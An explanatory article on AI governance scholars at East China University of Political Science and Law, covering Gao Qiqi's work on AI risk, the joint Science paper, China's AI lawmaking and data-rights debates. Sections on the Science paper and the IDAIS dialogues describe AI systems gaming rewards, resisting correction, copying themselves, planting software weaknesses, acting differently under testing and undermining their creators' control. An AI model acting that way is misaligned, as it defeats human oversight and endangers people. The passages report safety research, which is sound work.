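# AI governance scholars at East China University of Political Science and Law

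## Who studies AI governance at East China University of Political Science and Law?

East China University of Political Science and Law (ECUPL, 华东政法大学) is a law university in Shanghai. Some of its scholars write about the risks of advanced AI systems, who may hold and sell data, and what a Chinese AI law should contain. The political scientist Gao Qiqi, the best known of them abroad, has left for Fudan University, also in Shanghai. Most of the others are lawyers. ECUPL is separate from the similarly named China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing, whose scholars work on the same questions and sometimes on the same texts.

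ECUPL's 2024 presentation, *East China University of Political Science and Law*, dates the university's origin to June 1952, when Fudan, Nanjing, Xiamen, St. John's and several other universities began to merge their teaching in law, political science and sociology. Law has remained its main focus. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *East China University of Political Science and Law* (2023) lists more than 18,000 students, 1,300 faculty members, 19 schools and over 180 research institutes. That is roughly one institute for every seven faculty members, so the title of institute director doesn't necessarily imply a large staff.

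In *智能互联网时代的法律变革* (2018), an article on legal change in the age of the smart internet, Ma Changshan, a professor at the university, gave an early explanation of why AI matters to a law school. He argued that people now live in physical and virtual spaces at once and act together with machines, and that algorithms set much of the order. Existing rules do not cover such conduct well, and courts struggle with the resulting disputes. For instance, if a person and a program act jointly, it becomes harder to say who did what and what caused the harm. On this view, AI affects the ordinary subjects of a law faculty, from liability to procedure.

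Government policy and funding also gave scholars reasons to study AI governance. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI plan that set 2025 as the target for a first body of AI laws, and research money was available for work that fitted national priorities. Ma's article came out of a National Social Science Fund project, under a programme for explaining the Communist Party's 19th Congress. The subject is now a routine part of the university's recruitment. ECUPL's hiring plan for 2025, *华东政法大学2025年度教学科研人员招聘计划*, lists network and information law alongside criminal and constitutional law.

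### The scholars and their institutes

Gao Qiqi built the political science side of AI governance research at ECUPL. His author biography at Donner, a Dutch bookseller, lists him as director of the university's Institute of Political Science and its Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Index. It also lists him as a member of a national committee for AI governance and a vice-chairman of several learned societies, including a committee on cyberspace security strategy and law.

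He no longer works at ECUPL. Fudan University's page for his project *加快数字化发展与建设数字中国的政治保障研究*, dated 9 September 2025, lists him as a professor of international politics in its School of International Relations and Public Affairs. He signed a paper on extreme AI risks in *Science* as an ECUPL professor in 2024, so he most likely moved between then and September 2025. Only his work from before the move belongs to ECUPL's record.

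Ma Changshan, a legal theorist, is the senior figure on the legal side. *Professor Ma Changshan, East China University of Political Science and Law professor* (2023), a guest lecture notice from Jiangxi University of Science and Technology, lists him as head of ECUPL's Digital Rule of Law Institute, the university's centre for law and digital technology, and as president of the digital law association within the Shanghai Law Society. The association post is relevant to his influence because it puts him at the head of the city's professional circle in the field.

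Han Xuzhi was an associate professor at ECUPL in March 2024, when he helped write one of the best-known proposals for a national AI law. The Digital Rule of Law Institute published it on its WeChat account.

Gao Fuping, unlike Gao Qiqi, is a jurist. He studies who may use data, on what terms, and how they can pass from one holder to another. *資料流程通理論*, his article on the theory of data circulation, starts from the economic premise that scattered data gain their value only when they move and someone combines them for analysis. He concludes that the law has to make that movement possible. He treats AI mainly as the reason data have become worth moving.

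### How China makes rules on AI, and where scholars come in

"Chinese AI regulation" can mean several different things, and a scholar's chances of influencing a text depend a good deal on which one is involved.

| Kind of rule | Who makes it | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| National law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | The Cybersecurity Law, with AI clauses since its latest revision |
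| Administrative regulation | The State Council | The measures on internet information services, on the 2026 list for revision |
| Ministry rule | A ministry or agency, often several together | Rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI |
| Local regulation | A provincial or municipal people's congress or its standing committee | City and provincial regulations on AI |
| Court guidance | The Supreme People's Court | Planned guidance on AI and data property rights |

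National law ranks highest, and local regulations may not contradict it. Most AI-specific regulation so far has come from ministry rules. Zhi Zhenfeng, a jurist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, credited these rules with dealing promptly with new problems in *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), an interview in the official legal newspaper, Legal Daily. He also wanted the provisions on algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment to be moved to a higher level of law in time, to give them more authority.

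The Supreme People's Court cannot pass statutes, but it issues interpretations that judges across the country use to apply them. In May 2026 Liu Guixiang, a senior member of the court, announced new guidance on AI and data property rights for 2026 to 2030, according to Xinhua's *China to Refine AI-related Legal Framework* (2026). This guidance may be as important as any AI statute to a specialist in data law such as Gao Fuping, because judges have to decide disputes over data even when the legislature has not settled who owns the data.

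The amendment of the Road Traffic Safety Law illustrates the normal path to a national law. The Ministry of Public Security wrote the draft, which was on the 2025 legislative plan but was delayed and moved to the 2026 plan. In *China's 2026 legislative work plan* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm attributed the difficulty to technology, because the existing act assumes a human driver who holds a licence and collects penalty points. On 25 August 2026 the Standing Committee began its first reading of a version with a new chapter on autonomous vehicles. According to Xinhua's *China reviews road safety law amendment with new autonomous driving rules* (2026), the chapter covers the conditions for using public roads, the handling of traffic violations, and insurance. A bill normally goes through three readings before the vote.

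Outsiders can contribute at several points in this process. China's Legislation Law allows the drafters of a technical bill to bring in specialists or commission a university to write the text. Scholars can also write a draft unasked. Such a draft has no official force, but it gives officials finished wording where they may have none and lets professors set the terms of the discussion early.

Gao Qiqi's seat on a national committee is the clearest case at ECUPL of a scholar reaching officials more through a position than through texts. The science ministry set up the committee in 2019. It had eight members, according to his biography, and issued a set of principles for AI governance in its first year. A seat lets a scholar present his views to officials, but it doesn't show which sentences of the principles, if any, he wrote. State-funded research is a slower channel. Fudan lists Gao's project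 on the political conditions for a "digital China" as a major project of the National Social Science Fund, running from 2018 to 2020. Such projects address questions the state wants answered, but they usually produce a study, which officials can ignore.

Local regulations are more accessible to scholars. City legislatures publish drafts for comment and hold meetings with experts, and the university, which has 1,300 staff, is in Shanghai. Local regulations can also have influence elsewhere. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), in the state magazine Liaowang, described local AI legislation as scouting the way for more forward-looking national rules on AI safety. Zhi similarly said in his interview that local legislation, pilot schemes and court cases provide samples that a national law can later draw on. If that is right, a clause that a professor gets into a Shanghai regulation might be copied, though it would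 be harder to trace the copy back to the professor.

Contact with courts often takes the form of seminars and joint research. In *A Transferable Model of Judicial Reform*, a conference paper abstract, Ma Changshan described how China brings AI into its courts through coordination between levels of government, local experiment and "government-academia cooperation". He is an interested party, since his own institute works in this field, but his description fits a system in which individual courts try out tools and want legal scholars to help justify and correct them.

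### The national AI law at the end of 2026

China has no comprehensive AI law. The government has been promising one, in varying words, for more than three years but has not published an official draft.

According to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), a discussion by specialists at a Stanford University project, the State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards an Artificial Intelligence Law, a few months after ChatGPT had drawn worldwide attention. Its 2024 plan still listed the law among the bills in preparation. The law firm Akin Gump, in *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), took this to mean that a draft would reach the legislature that year, but none did. The legal directory Chambers later described a shift from a single AI statute to building on existing law.

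That description already looks somewhat dated. During 2026 official language moved back towards a comprehensive law, if unevenly. In March the legislature promised only further research on AI legislation. Xinhua's *Minister* (2026) quotes the justice minister, He Rong, as saying that her ministry would speed up its part of that research. On 11 May the State Council and the Standing Committee both published their work plans for the year. The State Council promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", as translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). But that promise is in the preface. The State Council's plan itself lists 14 draft laws for submission, each with a ministry responsible for it, and 28 more in preparation, and neither group includes an AI law.

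The Standing Committee was equally cautious, asking the relevant bodies to proceed with research and drafting but leaving the timing of any review to depend on circumstances. Preparatory items like this can go years without review.

Since then the push has come mainly from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. On 31 July its spokesman, Jiang Yi, promised faster progress on "the AI Law", according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. That is more definite than the "comprehensive legislation" of the May plan. After another agency briefing on 3 November, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that work on a basic, comprehensive law would accelerate and that no unified national statute yet existed. Three days later the Standing Committee closed its session, still without a domestic AI bill to debate. The session's results included new laws on corruption,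 public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities, and the ratification of an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

Zhi Zhenfeng defended the delay in the Legal Daily interview, arguing that AI is too varied for one early statute. He said its uses differ so much between industries that a general law would offer only vague principles, whereas narrow rules can deal with a known problem and change quickly. In his view, a comprehensive law should wait until legislators understand how the technology develops, how industry uses it, and how the present rules are working. But AI may change too quickly for legislators ever to understand how it develops. Zhi himself named gaps that narrow rules have left open, including the circulation of data, intellectual property, and the division of liability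 between developers, providers and users. Dai Xin, a vice-dean of Peking University's law school who spoke in the same interview, suggested something like a middle course, in which a statute would set out which values everyone in the industry must attend to and who decides what, while leaving room for experiment.

Scholars have meanwhile drafted AI laws of their own. The first draft to become widely known came from a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in 2023 and was the subject of the DigiChina forum. Various legal institutes and universities jointly published a second version of this "model law" on 16 April 2024. According to Akin Gump's summary, its main mechanism was a negative list. Activities on the list would need a licence, while all others would need only registration, to avoid overburdening companies. Zhejiang University also has a version, which Caixin listed as a keyword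 for its November report.

ECUPL's name is attached to a different text, published a month before the second model law. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2024) is a complete draft statute of more than ninety articles, ranging from general principles to support for industry and the rights of users. Its subtitle marks it as a draft for suggestions from scholars. The seven drafters came from seven institutions: five law-focused universities, including ECUPL and China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing; Beihang University, an engineering school; and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research body. Han Xuzhi was the only drafter from ECUPL. ECUPL's Digital Rule of Law Institute issued the text on 16 March 2024, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had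 translated it into English by 2 May, citing the institute's WeChat account as the source. The first drafter listed is Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law, though foreign readers could easily take the text for ECUPL's own proposal because ECUPL's institute issued it.

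## What has Gao Qiqi argued about AI risk and its global governance?

Gao Qiqi is a political scientist whose work on AI is mainly about power. He asks whether states can still govern companies that understand the technology better than officials do, and what happens to sovereignty if machines start to act on their own. Readers abroad mostly know him for *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), which he wrote with Bengio, Hinton and 22 others, and which deals instead with training methods, safety tests and licences. He had been publishing on AI for five years when the paper's preprint appeared in October 2023.

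### States, platforms and machines

In 2018 Gao Qiqi published a book on taming the "cyber-leviathan". The image comes from Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 named the all-powerful state after a biblical sea monster and argued that people needed such a power to keep them from fighting one another. In the digital version, that power may belong to a company or a machine that nobody agreed to obey. In 2019 Gao published an article on the global governance of AI in *World Economics and Politics*, a Chinese journal of international relations. Two more articles followed in 2023, one on the state's digital capacity and one on the global governance of GPT, the technology behind ChatGPT. He proposed a framework of "technological multilateralism" for governing GPT.

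At Fudan, he returned to both 2023 themes in *计算政治学的方法论创新、议题拓展与共同体建设* (2026), an article on computational political science, which China added to its official list of disciplines in 2024. He wants the field both to bring computing methods into the study of politics and to have political scientists help steer computing. The article came out in January 2026, but he had consulted its web sources by May 2025, so it doesn't cover the AI systems of the past year and a half.

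Gao Qiqi doubts the common assumption that digitisation strengthens the state by giving it more of the information that governing depends on. He writes that internet platforms have far more skilled staff and a better grasp of new technology, while the state mostly reacts. He proposes that the state keep relying on key technology companies to drive digitisation while building its own digital capacity. A difficulty with this proposal is that the state would depend on these companies for the expertise it needs to judge them.

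Gao acknowledges part of this problem. He notes that strict regulation can restrain capital and break up monopolies but may slow digitisation, and that innovation comes more easily where regulation is weak. He concludes that too much regulation and none at all are both harmful, but gives no test for finding the right level between them. He also does not explain how a ministry would recruit skilled people from the platforms.

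Gao warns that general-purpose AI may arrive sooner than expected and bring unemployment (失业), disorder (失序) and loss of control (失控). He takes this list from his May 2023 article on GPT, so he was writing about loss of control some months before the preprint of the joint paper.

Most of these harms haven't happened yet, so social scientists have little data on them. In his 2026 article, Gao Qiqi suggests working around this by reasoning forward from political philosophy and by using "imaginative narrative", by which he means realistic accounts of possible futures rather than science fiction. He would start from an ideal goal and work out how to reach it. This could help with planning, but it does little to show how likely a given harm is, and he offers no way to tell a good narrative from a bad one. He also recommends machine-learning forecasts based on GDELT, a database of events coded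 from decades of news. Those forecasts would be better supported for wars and protests, which have precedents, than for a loss of control over AI.

Gao writes that ChatGPT already shows some features of consciousness and that more general AI may well develop a consciousness of its own. He therefore counts "robot sovereignty" as part of digital sovereignty and asks whether it would challenge state sovereignty or human autonomy. This argument is the weakest part of his account of AI risk. His only reference for the prospect of machine consciousness is a television interview with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. A system could also escape human control without being conscious, and sovereignty normally requires others to recognise a claim to rule.

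His other, more practical point about sovereignty is that countries with no company able to build a large model independently will have to ask whose model their citizens are using and whether their own regulators have any control over it.

### Blockchain and the United Nations

Gao Qiqi also wrote a book on AI governance and blockchain. According to Donner, his co-author was Jiteng Zhang, a research fellow at ECUPL's Institute of Political Science. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep, so no single party can easily rewrite it. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out an agreed step as soon as certain conditions are met.

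Gao wants to solve an old problem in international relations, which is that governments can't be sure others will keep their promises. In a 2026 article, he proposes locking an agreement into a smart contract, which would execute itself and remove some of the uncertainty. Suppose several governments agreed to limit the training of very powerful models and each paid a deposit. If one of them broke the limit, the contract would pay its deposit to the others without anyone having to decide on a penalty.

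But the contract can only act on information that people supply. Inspectors would have to check a data centre to establish whether a government had trained a forbidden model before the contract could respond. States that don't trust each other would argue over the inspection much as they now argue over treaties. The contract also couldn't switch off the model, although it could move money.

He also suggests that a global blockchain-based digital currency could fund global governance and make it more legitimate. His own discussion of Bitcoin gives reason to doubt this. He describes Bitcoin as a revolt against state sovereignty that created a kind of virtual nation, attractive while governments tolerated it but liable to collapse once they tightened the rules. He adds that states absorb digital power by issuing their own digital currencies. A global currency would need the consent of these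 same states, and he doesn't explain why they would give it.

Gao cites the Hollywood strikes of 2023, the first across the whole industry in more than 60 years, as a sign of unease about AI. If such problems spread, he argues, the United Nations will need to set up a mechanism to govern AI, as its secretary-general, António Guterres, has repeatedly urged. He does not say what powers this mechanism would have. Waiting for problems to spread also makes more sense for unemployment than for loss of control over AI, because job losses build up in public view, while a dangerous system might give much less warning.

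### The joint paper in *Science*

Gao Qiqi, at ECUPL, was one of four authors, out of 25, who worked at Chinese universities. The other three were at Tsinghua University in Beijing: Andrew Yao, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner; Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the internet company Baidu; and Xue Lan, a public policy scholar. The authors call it a consensus paper. Gao's name on it shows that he accepted the argument, but it doesn't show which passages, if any, he wrote.

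Bengio and colleagues begin with the speed of AI progress. Investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year, while chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these rates meant that effective computing power for the largest training runs was growing about tenfold a year (3 × 1.4 × 2.5 = 10.5). Technology companies had enough cash to make their latest runs 100 to 1,000 times larger. Bengio and colleagues didn't claim to know when AI would outperform people across many critical fields, but they thought governments had to take seriously the possibility that it could happen in this decade or the next.

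Companies were building autonomous systems that pursue goals and act in the world, and such a system can end up with the wrong goal. A malicious developer may give it a harmful goal. A well-meaning developer trains it with a reward signal, a score meant to measure what the developer wants, but the system may learn to raise the score without doing what was intended. Training data also never cover every situation, so a system that behaved well in training may pursue a different goal in a new setting.

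A capable system with a bad goal might then resist correction. It could win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself across servers as computer worms do, or plant weaknesses in software and exploit them later. The paper also describes how people might hand over control themselves. If AI works faster and more cheaply than staff, then companies, governments and armies that insist on checking its decisions may lose out to rivals that don't. According to the paper, either route could at worst lead to large-scale loss of life and the marginalisation or extinction of humanity.

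Each step in this argument is a possibility, and the authors give no probability for the whole chain. In 2024 some of the failures they feared, such as systems taking control of their own reward, existed only in theory or in laboratory experiments. They still argue for acting because they think being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early.

#### What the authors ask for

The research agenda has two parts. The first aims to make AI reliably safe. It includes overseeing systems that can produce false but convincing answers, making their behaviour predictable in new situations, and understanding how they work internally. It also includes reducing bias and reflecting the values of the many populations AI will affect. The second part aims to help governments and limit the damage when safety measures fail. It includes tests for dangerous capabilities, tests of whether a system is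 inclined to use them, and defences against AI-enabled attacks.

Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that only 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety. They ask large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The first figure is a share of papers and the second a share of money, so they don't show how large an increase this would be. They call the proposed share comparable to spending on capabilities but give no calculation to support this.

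Their governance proposals would place most of the burden on the developers of the few most powerful systems:

- Regulators would require developers to register key information about these systems and report incidents, and would monitor the use of supercomputers. Outside auditors would get full access to a model from the start of its development.
- Before taking a risky step, a developer would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk stays within limits set by the government. Aviation and medical device companies already work this way.
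- Developers and owners would be liable for harm that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.
- For exceptionally capable systems, governments would prepare to license development, halt it if worrying capabilities appeared, and demand security strong enough to keep out state-backed hackers.

Automatic triggers link these proposals. Governments would agree in advance on capability milestones, and strict requirements would take effect when a model reached one. If progress slowed, the requirements would relax. This approach is politically attractive because people who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still agree on what to do if it reaches a certain point. Until such laws exist, the authors want companies to make similar "if-then" commitments.

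The triggers depend on tests whose limits the authors acknowledge. Tests can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous capability, but they can't reliably show that it lacks one, because slightly different settings or later improvements may bring it out. A system might also behave differently during testing. A threshold could therefore be crossed some time before anyone noticed. The authors propose large safety margins and a safety case, in which the developer has to prove that the system is safe, rather than the regulator having to prove that it is dangerous. This helps, but the developer's evidence will come partly from the same imperfect tests.

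### Where the paper and his own work differ

Gao Qiqi's texts and the joint paper both state that people could lose control of AI, that preparation can't wait for proof, and that governments know less than the companies they regulate. Their remedies for this knowledge gap differ somewhat. Gao Qiqi's 2026 article calls for a more capable state. Bengio and colleagues also want better-funded and more expert regulators, but they doubt that governments can build the expertise quickly, which is one reason they ask developers to carry the burden of proof.

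Gao discusses sovereignty, blockchain and a role for the UN only in his own work, not in the 2024 paper he co-authored. Only his own work names unemployment as a risk, although the paper does predict that AI will compete with human workers. His 2026 article does not mention a safety budget, capability triggers, licences or the power to halt development, all of which he endorsed in 2024. He wrote the article to lay out a research field, so the omission is weak evidence of what he thinks of those measures.

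The sharper difference concerns competition. The joint paper describes rivalry between companies and between states as a cause of the danger, because it rewards whoever cuts corners on safety. Gao Qiqi wants China to gain the initiative in the new technological revolution, and thinks that to do this it must rely on innovative companies, backed by capital and working within the law. Someone could hold both views, for instance by wanting every leading country to accept the same limits while it competes. He doesn't explain in the article how he would combine them, which would matter most if a safety rule slowed Chinese companies but not their rivals.

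Bengio and colleagues reject the common objection that work on extreme risks draws money and attention away from harms people already suffer, such as discrimination by algorithms. They say this is "not a question of either/or", because present and future harms often share mechanisms and solutions. That is fair for some of their proposals, since outside audits and liability would also help people harmed by biased systems today, and their research agenda covers bias. It is less convincing for security against state-backed hackers or tests for pandemic pathogens, which do little for someone denied a loan by an algorithm. Regulators with few staff would still have to choose between work on present harms and work on extreme risks.

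Another objection is that such rules would slow useful development. The paper Gao Qiqi signed would spare small, predictable models and low-risk academic research, and it notes that a safety case is easier to make for a system with limited abilities. However, it accepts that governments may have to stop development at the frontier altogether. But Gao has himself warned against excessive regulation, which suggests that he takes this objection seriously.

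### The national committee and the international dialogues

Gao Qiqi joined the national AI governance committee several years before the joint paper. In 2019 the committee issued eight principles, subtitled "developing responsible AI". *人工智能全球合作不会是“零和博弈”*, a commentary on the news site Huanqiu, presents them as a Chinese contribution to international cooperation and highlights the principles of harmony and friendliness, inclusion and sharing, and open cooperation. The other five are fairness, privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, and agile governance, which means that officials adjust the rules as the technology changes.

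Of the eight principles, safety and controllability is the closest to the concerns of the joint *Science* paper. But the principles state aims without thresholds or penalties, so a company could endorse all eight without changing much. The paper's triggers and safety cases are meant to supply what such documents omit.

Xue Lan, another of the paper's authors, chairs China's National Expert Committee on AI Governance, according to Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026). This is probably the committee Gao served on, under a different English name. If so, two of the paper's four authors from Chinese universities had served on it, which may help explain how Gao, a political scientist from a law university, joined a group of mostly computer scientists.

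Gao later took part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, apparently only while he was at Fudan. A copy of the IDAIS website lists him as a Fudan professor among the signatories of the statement from the Shanghai meeting of 22 to 25 July 2025. It does not list him for the earlier meetings near Oxford and in Beijing and Venice.

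The evidence that Gao Qiqi signed the statement is reasonable but not conclusive. He is not listed on the IDAIS pages kept by FAR.AI, a research organisation whose head also signed, but that list marks only one person as a Shanghai signatory, so it is plainly out of date. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, names several of the better-known signatories but not Gao, and adds that there were others.

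The Shanghai statement made three requests. Developers should assure the safety of advanced models by testing them rigorously before release and monitoring them before and after it. Countries should agree on verifiable red lines that AI must never cross, and an international body should coordinate standards. Researchers should work on systems that are safe by design instead of adding protections afterwards. The first request closely follows the *Science* paper. The second is closer to Gao Qiqi's long-standing interest in global institutions, and it faces the same verification problem as his smart contracts.

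The evidence had changed since 2024. Concordia AI noted that earlier IDAIS statements had treated the risks as largely in the future, whereas the Shanghai signatories said that some existing systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control. If Gao Qiqi signed, he endorsed a claim stronger than the one in the joint paper a year earlier and much more concrete than the "loss of control" on his own list of risks.

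The dialogues have since moved towards misuse. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), participants at the fifth meeting warned that attackers with minimal technical skill could gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, and that biological misuse could follow soon after. Gao Qiqi's 2026 article doesn't discuss either danger. The Tsinghua report names only a few of the London signatories, so it's unclear whether he was one of them.

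## What do Gao Fuping and the university's other lawyers argue about data, rights and an AI law?

Gao Fuping argues that the law should protect people from harmful uses of information about them, but shouldn't let each person decide who may use it. This view suits AI developers, who need data from far more people than they can ask. While heading ECUPL's data law research centre, he set it out in *个人信息保护* (2018), an article on replacing individual control of personal information with social control. The article predates both China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 and generative AI, so anyone applying its argument to model training has to infer some of the consequences.

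### The case against individual control

In 2018 Chinese consumer and cybersecurity law required companies to obtain consent before they collected or used personal information. According to Gao Fuping, no other country had made consent a general condition in this way. Regulators enforced the requirement, and in 2015 Shanghai's commerce regulator fined a financial information company 500,000 yuan for unlawfully collecting and using consumers' information.

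Civil courts, however, were divided over whether tracking users without their express consent was unlawful. A web user, Zhu Ye, sued the search company Baidu for using cookies to track browsing and target advertisements. The first court found for Zhu because there was no express consent. The appeal court disagreed, holding that the cookie records weren't personal information and that implied consent was enough. A company could therefore be fined for conduct that might not be a civil wrong.

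Gao Fuping traces individual control over personal data to a European tradition based on human dignity and an American one based on personal freedom. He says neither tradition made control absolute. Germany's constitutional court recognised a right to "informational self-determination" in a 1983 census case but accepted limits on it. Under the EU's data protection regulation, consent is only one of six grounds for using personal data. He concludes that control is a means of protecting dignity, freedom and equality, and that lawmakers shouldn't turn it into a right to exclude everyone else.

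Gao Fuping mainly argues that personal information has a public function. It lets other people recognise someone and judge what that person is like. A lender needs to know whether a borrower can repay, and an employer needs to know whether an applicant is honest. He speaks of a public "right to identify" the people one deals with. In his view, people don't have exclusive control over sensor and browsing records just because the records are connected with them. Even a name isn't exclusive, since the law stops impostors from using it but lets other people have the same one.

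This argument works better against ownership than against a right to object, because people can stop some uses of things they don't own, as the example of names shows. Gao Fuping also draws on the American political scientist Priscilla Regan, who held that privacy has value for society as a whole and that nobody can easily have it unless everyone has a minimum level of it. He infers that society should set the level of protection. But society could set it high and forbid some uses even where people have agreed to them, so social control might be stricter on companies than individual control.

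### Who should hold rights in data?

Gao Fuping's premise that data gain value through circulation is a reason to let those who gather and process data use them and pass them on, even if nobody owns the underlying information. His 2018 discussion of trade secrets suggests how far such rights might go. A trade secret depends on actual control, and its holder can act against someone who obtains it improperly but has no monopoly over the information. On the same principle, a company could stop a rival from stealing its dataset but not from collecting the same facts independently.

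The central government took up the question in December 2022, in a policy known as the "Twenty Data Measures". It separates the rights to hold data resources, to process and use data, and to market data products. Different parties can have each right, so data can move without anyone first deciding who owns the data outright. *论作为法律关系的数据持有*, an article on data holding as a legal relationship, describes holding as actual control of a copy. When a holder shares the data, the recipient gets another copy and becomes a holder too. This is close to Gao Fuping's idea of information as something many people can use at once.

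However, the policy also protects the people and businesses that data come from. Shen Weixing (2025), in *论数据来源者与数据处理者的权利义务关系*, quotes a clause that bases the use of data on informed consent or another legal ground. The clause also entitles these sources to obtain, or to copy and transfer, data they helped generate. Gao Fuping's theory fits this clause less well than it fits the policy's aim of getting data to circulate.

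The policy isn't a statute, and legal scholars disagree about how to turn it into one:

- Ning Yuan (2023), in *从数据生产到数据流通*, argues that separating the three rights doesn't settle who controls data in the first place, and would give initial control to whoever produced them.
- Wang Liming (2023), in *数据何以确权*, wants a law that respects the prior rights of data sources and gives processors property rights of their own.
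- Shen (2023), in *Data Property Rights*, starts from a separation between owning data and having the right to use and profit from them.
- Zhou Hanhua (2023), in *数据确权的误区*, opposes property rights in data altogether, because too many right-holders could block one another and leave data unused. He would rely on liability for harm.

Gao Fuping is closest to Zhou in his worry that permissions will hold up useful work.

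Officials have started registering data without a settled theory. According to China IPR's *Data as Intellectual Property*, three government bodies run parallel registers for data as intellectual property, as property and as financial assets. Courts treat an intellectual property certificate only as preliminary evidence. Most of the registrations are for companies' own product development, and the markets for trading data remain immature. Registration has therefore done less so far to get data circulating than policymakers hoped.

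### A driver objects

Suppose a carmaker records the speed, braking and location of its cars. It gives the records to a developer, who trains a model to predict how people behave in traffic. One driver objects. The table compares how a strict version of individual control and Gao Fuping's 2018 principles would treat this case.

| Step | Strict individual control | Gao Fuping's approach |
|---|---|---|
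| The carmaker collects records | It needs the driver's consent | It may collect them for a lawful purpose, subject to legal duties |
| The carmaker shares them | It needs consent to the sharing | It may share them if both companies observe those duties |
| The developer trains a model | It may do so only for a purpose the driver accepted | It may do so unless the use harms the driver's basic rights |
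| The driver objects | Both companies must stop using the driver's records | The driver must point to misuse or harm |

Current law falls between the two columns. The 2021 law gives the driver rights to know about and decide on the use of personal information, and to copy, correct, delete or transfer it, as Wang Qinghua (2022) explains in *个人信息权的体系化解释*. Specific rules for generative AI, quoted in Xinmin Weekly (2025), also require companies that train such systems on personal information to have consent or another legal ground. These rules probably wouldn't cover a model that only predicts traffic, but they would cover a chatbot trained on the same records.

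Zhang Xinbao (2024), in *生成式人工智能训练语料的个人信息保护研究*, would keep the consent requirement but make consent easier to get. He thinks developers still need permission to train on undisclosed personal information, which would include most driving records, but he would loosely interpret the limits on what it can be used for. He also accepts that technology restricts what people can demand after training, since removing a record's influence from a model may be harder than deleting it from a database.

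Gao Fuping's approach largely avoids that problem, but the driver would have to show harm, and an American case in his footnotes suggests how hard that is. A bank lost tapes containing customers' personal information in transit, and the court dismissed the customers' claim because the harm they feared was hypothetical. A driver who suspects that a model has learned from a journey to a clinic would be in a similar position.

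Xie Zhengshan (2020), in *数据驱动时代的数据隐私保护*, proposes a remedy partly for self-driving cars. Xie agrees that individual control requires people to manage their own privacy better than they can, but would make carmakers trustees of the data. Drivers would then depend less on consent forms and proving harm, because the carmaker would owe them a duty of loyalty from the start.

#### The reply from defenders of individual rights

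Zhu Zhen (2022), in *捍卫权利模式*, a defence of the rights model, accepts that personal information has a public side but denies that this defeats individual rights, and argues that some public interests support them. Zhu also distinguishes a person's right from the state's general duty to protect information. For example, if a driver has a right, the carmaker owes something to that driver in particular, and the driver can demand it. Under a general duty, the driver may have to wait for a regulator to act.

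This is a good answer to Gao Fuping's argument from the public function of information, although it doesn't show that every use needs consent. Zhu himself would write the legislation mainly as duties and prohibitions. It is also possible to defend individual control without treating data as property. Zhou Hanhua, who opposes data property rights, had earlier defended control over personal information as a new right in public law, in *个人信息保护的法律定位* (2020).

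Other scholars have moved partly towards Gao Fuping's position. Mei Xiaying (2022), in *社会风险控制抑或个人权益保护*, reads the 2021 law as a means of controlling risks to society as well as protecting individuals. Zhang Xiang (2022), in *个人信息权的宪法（学）证成*, keeps a constitutional right to personal information but bases it on the free development of personality instead of full control. On Zhang's view, the driver's strongest complaint would be about how the companies use the model, for instance if they used it to manipulate or exclude people.

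#### Training data in his colleagues' work

Two recent ECUPL articles deal directly with training data. In *机器学习中已公开个人数据的合法利用路径* (2026), Wang Wanqing supports the open use of personal data that are already public, but with checks at each stage. Before copying data from websites, developers would assess whether the copying was legitimate and seek licensed access where it might damage a competitor's interests. They would then apply safeguards suited to the type of information. Once the product was on the market, they would disclose their training data so that people could intervene. This disclosure would give individuals more say than Gao Fuping's 2018 argument would require.

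Ruan Kaixin and Huang Xinyu (2024), in *生成式人工智能数据训练中的版权问题研究*, argue that training on copyrighted works is fair use if the system generally produces content that doesn't infringe copyright, and infringement if it generally produces content that does. A developer may therefore not know whether the training was legal until the system is in use. They also argue that operators who took precautions and corrected mistakes shouldn't have to pay damages for infringing output. The Guangzhou Internet Court also considered precautions in a case reported by Xinmin Weekly, ordering a generative AI platform to block infringing images and pay 10,000 yuan because it hadn't taken reasonable care.

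### Ma Changshan on digital human rights

Ma Changshan starts with the people technology affects. In 2019 he proposed a "fourth generation" of human rights for a society run largely through data and algorithms. Scholars commonly describe the first three generations as civil and political rights, economic and social rights, and collective rights such as the right to development. Supporters of digital human rights argue that people need protection when they use digital technology because ordinary life now depends on it.

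Song Baozhen and Zhao Qiang's 2024 review of Chinese research on digital law, *中国数字法学研究的奠基与深拓*, describes three camps on digital human rights. Ma belongs to the first. His main opponent, Liu Zhiqiang, replies that the proposal follows the same model as second-generation rights, and merely adds content to existing human rights and puts them in digital form. A middle group accepts digital human rights as new rights but sees them as an upgrade of older ones.

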